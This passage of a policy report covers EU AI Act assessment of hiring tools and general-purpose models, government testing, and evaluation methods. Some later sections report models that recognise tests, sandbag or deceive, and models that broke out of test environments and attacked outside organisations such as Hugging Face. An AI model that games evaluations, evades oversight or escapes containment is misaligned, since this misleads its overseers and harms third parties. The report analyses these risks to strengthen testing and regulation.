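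This makes the decision easier to check, but a combined score can hide an important change. If the ranking tool became more accurate overall while overlooking more women who were suitable, its combined score might stay the same. The Act requires a system to meet every requirement, so good accuracy cannot make up for poor fairness. Ferrario accepts that no set of weights suits every system and asks providers to declare and justify theirs. This would make the trade-off visible but would not prevent it.

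Ferrario's account also treats an added safeguard as a reason to call the system new. The Act's criterion, whether the change affects compliance, seems better for deciding when to test again. Ferrario more usefully proposes that providers write down the purpose and commitments precisely enough for someone else to compare two versions.

The same comparison matters for copies in use at the same time. Suppose the firm sells its tool under two names with different screens, and an authority finds the dropped pages in one. Ferrario points out that the Act has no test for whether the finding applies to the other.

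### A failure rate with an expiry date

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, would replace the yes or no of a conformity assessment with a claim about a failure rate. For the ranking tool, the claim might be that version 3.2, used on 70% web forms and 30% scans, makes a serious error in fewer than 5% of applications. The claim would hold for the next 10,000 applications. If the version changed, monitoring raised an alarm or the 10,000 ran out, recruiters would read every CV until the tool passed a new audit.

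deVadoss's main example uses 400 trials and allows a 2.5% chance of approving a system that fails 5% of the time or more. The system passes with at most 11 failures. Eleven failures are only 2.75% of 400, but the upper bound on the true rate is then just under 5%. This extends the reasoning behind the 3/n rule to tests with some failures. The price of the caution is that good systems often fail the audit: one with a true failure rate of 3% would pass slightly less than half the time.

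The declared mix of cases matters as much as the number of trials. A deployer could claim that it receives mostly web forms, which are easy to read. In deVadoss's simulations, letting deployers choose a favorable mix raised the chance that an unacceptable system would be approved from 0.2% to 46%. He proposes a financial penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mix and the real one.

An overall failure rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group. If 1% of cases fail 15% of the time and the rest fail 2% of the time, the system passes the 400-trial audit 85% of the time. A guarantee for that group would take about 312 trials from it, or 31,200 in total if the auditor samples at random. An auditor who can select directly from the group needs far fewer trials in total.

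deVadoss criticises the Act for stating neither the confidence of an assessment nor when it expires. The second point is only partly right, because a notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years. A declaration under internal control has no end date, however. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, makes a similar complaint, calling the Act's assessments "document-based and episodic", and proposes digital certificates that expire and that an authority can revoke.

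Regular renewal gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated 24 audits in a row, with some systems exactly at the 5% limit. When the auditor used the same standard each time, at least one of these systems passed in 23% of the simulations. Halving the permitted chance of error at each audit cut this to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable systems passed.

The proposal is also stricter than the Act because it treats any change of configuration as a substantial modification, so correcting a spelling mistake in the tool's instructions would end the claim. It counts all failures as equally harmful, and all its evidence comes from simulations. Still, an expiry date would usefully add to the Act's rule, because the firm would have to test again when the applicants have changed, even if the tool has not changed.

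### Agents that gain tools and memory

Suppose the firm turns the ranking tool into an agent and later lets it search the web for information about applicants. The existing rule can handle this change, because Schnurr lists new tools, new data sources and revised instructions among the changes that can affect compliance, and the firm knows when it makes them.

It is harder to tell when an agent's memory makes a new assessment necessary. If recruiters at one employer keep rejecting people with career breaks, an agent that remembers their choices may start to rank such people lower. Its behaviour would then have changed without a new release, and the same agent may behave differently at another employer. The firm could treat this as planned learning, but only if it set limits beforehand and can tell when the agent crosses them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour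 drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The firm would at least have to keep dated copies of each agent's memory and regularly run a fixed set of test applications through every employer's agent.

A general-purpose agent can also take on a high-risk purpose by itself. For example, an agent told to fill a vacancy might rank the applicants as one of many steps. Schnurr argues that Article 25 fits this case badly because it applies to someone who changes a system's purpose. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 extend the high-risk rules to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This helps to classify the agent, but it is still uncertain whether its maker or the employer has to assess it.

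### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers, and to check that the system still complies. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan, instead of a binding one, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

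Article 9 requires the firm to use the results to update its risk assessment. If its logs record 1,200 scans a year instead of the 400 it assumed, it must raise its estimate from five to 15 lost interviews and decide again whether the risk is acceptable. If it then replaces the file reader, it must determine whether the replacement is a substantial modification.

Monitoring is much better at finding large faults than small ones. deVadoss simulated a monitor for a system whose failure rate suddenly rose from 2%. When the rate rose to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, after 55 tasks on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm within 1,000 tasks in only 45% of the simulations. Those alarms came after 490 tasks on average, by which time the system would have failed about 39 times.

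A fall in recorded errors can also be misleading. If the firm sends all 1,200 scans to recruiters, the tool no longer makes errors on them, but the recruiters need 100 hours to read them at five minutes each. deVadoss therefore wants incident reports to include how much work people take over from the system and what that work costs.

Monitoring cannot replace testing before release, because it detects faults only after they have affected someone. In hiring, it may still miss wrongly rejected applicants unless recruiters also read a random sample of low-ranked applications in full, including the original files.

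## How are general-purpose models assessed before release?

The language model inside the ranking tool can also write software, translate contracts and answer chemistry questions. It has no single intended purpose to assess it against, so the AI Act doesn't require a conformity assessment or CE marking for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models must instead assess *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm made possible by these models' unusual abilities, such as a terrorist planning a biological attack with a model's help.

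### Which models count

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion fragments, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25.

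The threshold measures the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A provider can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for these models, assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

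If the software firm builds a general-purpose model into its ranking tool, the tool still needs its own conformity assessment, because testing whether the model can attack a power grid would not reveal the dropped pages.

### The steps in the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. The European Commission calls it a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, so a provider that does not sign it must demonstrate compliance another way.

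A provider that signs the Code first identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or democratic processes, and write scenarios that describe how each harm could happen.

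The provider then runs *dangerous-capability tests*, which measure whether a model can do something harmful if somebody wants it to. Testers may ask the model difficult questions about viruses or give it a copy of a company network to break into. In an *uplift study*, they compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Suppose 10 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task without the model and 20 of 50 complete it with the model. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error is about 18 points, so the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points.

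A model can also fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. The Code therefore requires *elicitation*, or working to bring out the model's full abilities. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant criminals could. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge.

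Next, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Suppose 2,000 criminal groups want to attack hospital computers and 20 have the skill. If the model gave another 40 groups the skill and its safeguards stopped 90% of those, it would add four capable groups to the original 20. Nobody knows such numbers precisely. The Code also accepts a verbal score or a risk matrix, though a matrix used here has the same faults as any other.

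The provider compares the result with *systemic risk tiers* that it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The provider must also add a safety margin. For example, a tier might begin where a model completes half of a set of realistic cyberattacks. A model that completes 45% has not reached that tier, but if better tools have usually raised scores by ten percentage points within months of a release, the provider should act as if it had.

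CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that providers still choose how much risk to accept but cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This applies only to undisclosed changes, because the Code lets a provider update its risk tiers if it records how and why it did so and gives the AI Office the new version. A provider under pressure from a competitor could therefore still raise its limits openly.

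If the risks are acceptable, the provider may proceed. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also involve independent outside evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process.

Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a *Model Report* with its test results, its reasons for accepting the risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to present only flattering examples. The AI Office does not have to approve the report. The report is due only by the time the model goes on the market, and the provider can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may first read about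 a dangerous ability when people are already using the model.

### An example: GPT-6 Astra

Companies also publish *system cards*, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, follows the company's Preparedness Framework rather than the Code's headings, but the steps are similar.

The risk in question was cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI announced that preliminary tests of Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the level it calls Critical. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, one level lower, at High. According to OpenAI, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

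- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's Astra model reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available, after strengthening its protections. These included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

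A model rated Critical can therefore still be released, because the rating describes what the model can do, while the release decision depends on the residual risk. The distinction is reasonable, but it changes what the developer has to prove. A developer can argue that a weak model would give little help even to a determined criminal. For Astra, the developer has to show that the safeguards hold against people who keep trying to get round them, so the attack success rate matters more than the capability score.

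Critical was the highest tier in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. Unless the company has since added another, Astra's rating leaves no higher cyber tier for it to reach, and the Code requires at least one. Without a higher tier, OpenAI also has no advance definition of a cyber ability that would be too dangerous to release under the present safeguards.

OpenAI (2026) continued to assess Astra after its release. On 22 September, it added Astra's results on updated versions of some of its alignment tests to the card. These tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that use Astra. The Code requires an updated report when a model gains tools or its use changes materially, so an always-on agent may need further assessment.

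Developers can also release different versions of a powerful model to different customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, describes two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. If a company can tell security researchers from criminals, this approach lets it give researchers the abilities they need without offering those abilities to everyone.

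### How far fairness is covered

Discrimination is not one of the four risks that every provider must assess under the Code. However, the Code includes non-discrimination among the examples that providers must draw on when looking for further risks, and it lists "discriminatory bias" as a model tendency that can give rise to systemic risk. A serious infringement of fundamental rights can also require an incident report.

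However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Bias in hiring hardly fits this description, because in the experiment with Black and white names, the model that favoured white applicants was the oldest of the 14. A provider could therefore comply with the Code without comparing how its model treats men and women.

It makes sense for the companies that build products to do most of this work, because a model's developer does not know who will apply to each employer and so cannot calculate a meaningful selection rate. But thousands of hiring tools may use the same model, and a small preference for one group would affect all of them. Developers could run paired tests with invented applicants once and share the results, which would cost far less than if every small software firm had to find the same bias separately. The firms would still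 have to test their own tools.

### Testing by governments

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it has no law to enforce and depends on companies to give it access. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter regard its hiring as an example for the EU. By offering high salaries and recruiting quickly, it has hired specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whom public bodies usually struggle to attract.

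The institute publishes some of its work. 高 (2026), writing in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that the institute reported in summer 2026 that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks in tests. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the institute published technical guidance in October on gaps in the testing of advanced models.

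The United States has taken a more secretive approach, using secret benchmarks to determine which models its voluntary framework covers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for the framework, which the White House completed by the August deadline. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under the order, the government and selected partners can get access to a model up to 30 days before its release, but the framework cannot be used as a licensing system.

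Little else about the framework is public. The White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Rozen (2026) writes in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or which metrics it would use. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework.

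Publishing the test questions could let a company train its model on them and show criminals which attacks the government fears most. These risks are a reason to keep the questions secret, but they do not justify hiding the definitions and the procedure. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that it does not clearly define either term.

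The framework also excludes models that anyone can download. Testing these models before release is especially valuable because a developer cannot withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that such models increase competition and help defenders, and they may well be right.

It is also debatable how voluntary the framework is. Yicai reports that in mid-June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls this system "soft compliance", in which a company can hardly refuse once the White House sees a security risk. A published law would at least let companies know in advance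 what could stop a release, and give them a rule to cite in court.

The testers' independence has since come into question. Staff of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the Commerce Department's testing body, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. Even if nobody interferes with a test, companies may suspect that its result reflects their relations with the White House. Jake Taylor, who established the US centre, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for public, standardised tests, which other researchers could repeat if a result were disputed.

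A California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report critical incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the law's implementation.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It might follow rules it would otherwise break, or deliberately perform badly on a dangerous task, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The Code counts this as a form of deception and requires testers to minimise it.

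If a model recognises tests, the measured failure rate can be far too low. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of tasks that it believes are real, never does so in a test it recognises, and recognises 90% of tests. In 3,000 tests, it would mistake only 300 for real tasks and would misbehave in about six. The testers would measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. If the model recognised every test, they would find no failures, and the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.1% however often the model misbehaved in real use.

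Testers have a fairly good way to check whether a model has dangerous abilities that it did not show when first tested. They can briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. A large jump after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability, although a few examples can also teach something new. In either case, a high score after training shows the developer what criminals with the same access could achieve.

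Checking how a model tends to behave is harder, because the training itself may change that behaviour. Testers can make the test more realistic, for example by using tasks from real work with the personal data removed. They can also check the model's written reasoning and internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have access to both where appropriate.

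Developers could train the model to stop mentioning tests, but it might still recognise them. According to the Code, training on examples of bad behaviour can also make later cases harder to find. Developers should therefore keep some detection methods out of training, widen their safety margin if the model often recognises tests, and monitor the model after release, when at least some of its tasks are real.

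### Short testing periods

The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The US order allows at most 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days. In that time, testers have to adapt their tests to the model, fix faults in them, run them and study the results. An automated test can finish overnight, but an uplift study in which novices practise laboratory work for eight weeks is too long for either period.

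OpenAI announced in August that Astra might be Critical and released it on 3 September, so outsiders had less than five weeks to respond to the warning. The company's own tests may have started much earlier, since developers do not have to wait for the finished model. The Code requires smaller evaluations at chosen points throughout development, for example each time training computation passes a certain level. It also allows a provider to reuse earlier results that are still appropriate.

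Testers can run slow studies on an earlier version of a model, as long as the final stage of training does not change the relevant ability much. They can check this by repeating quick tests on the final version. This approach works less well for outside evaluators, who often have no access to earlier versions and have to learn how the model behaves from the beginning.

Testing can also continue after release. The Code requires providers to give independent researchers free access to their most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one. Providers normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Late findings are useful if the provider can still restrict the model, but much less so if thousands of people have already downloaded it. Developers of downloadable models therefore have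 the strongest reason to allow more time for testing before release.

### Harm before release

All these steps lead up to a decision about release, but in summer 2026 models harmed outsiders during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Taylor also mentions a similar disclosure about a Meta system.

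Dangerous-capability tests carry this risk by design. To see the model's full abilities, testers give it good tools and may remove its safeguards, so it can be more dangerous than the version customers get. Cutting it off from the internet makes the test safer but less realistic, and the model may recognise more easily that it is being tested. Testers can balance safety and realism better by building a copy of part of the internet, with invented companies as targets, and having a separate system stop the test if the model contacts anything outside.

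The EU's AI Office asked both companies for information about the incidents after finding the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales.

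Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the two incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so the companies can argue that the Act did not yet apply. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

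The Act's text offers some support for that view. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would have little effect, although it could still refer to further work on a model already on the market. The Code is clearer, because its signatories also commit to managing risks during development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

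The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that escapes and hacks a real company hardly fits that definition, even though it is acting in the real world. The Commission's case is therefore probably stronger if the model was already on sale when it escaped than if the company never released it.

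The reason for the exemption does not extend to these incidents, whatever the Act now covers. The exemption lets researchers experiment without first completing the paperwork for a product, which is harmless to others as long as the experiment stays in the laboratory. Hugging Face, however, was affected without having agreed to take part in an experiment. Other laws, such as those against computer crime, still apply, but they mostly deal with what happens after an attack. To prevent an attack, a developer has to assess the risk before it first gives a powerful model tools and a network connection, which may be months before it decides whether to release the model.
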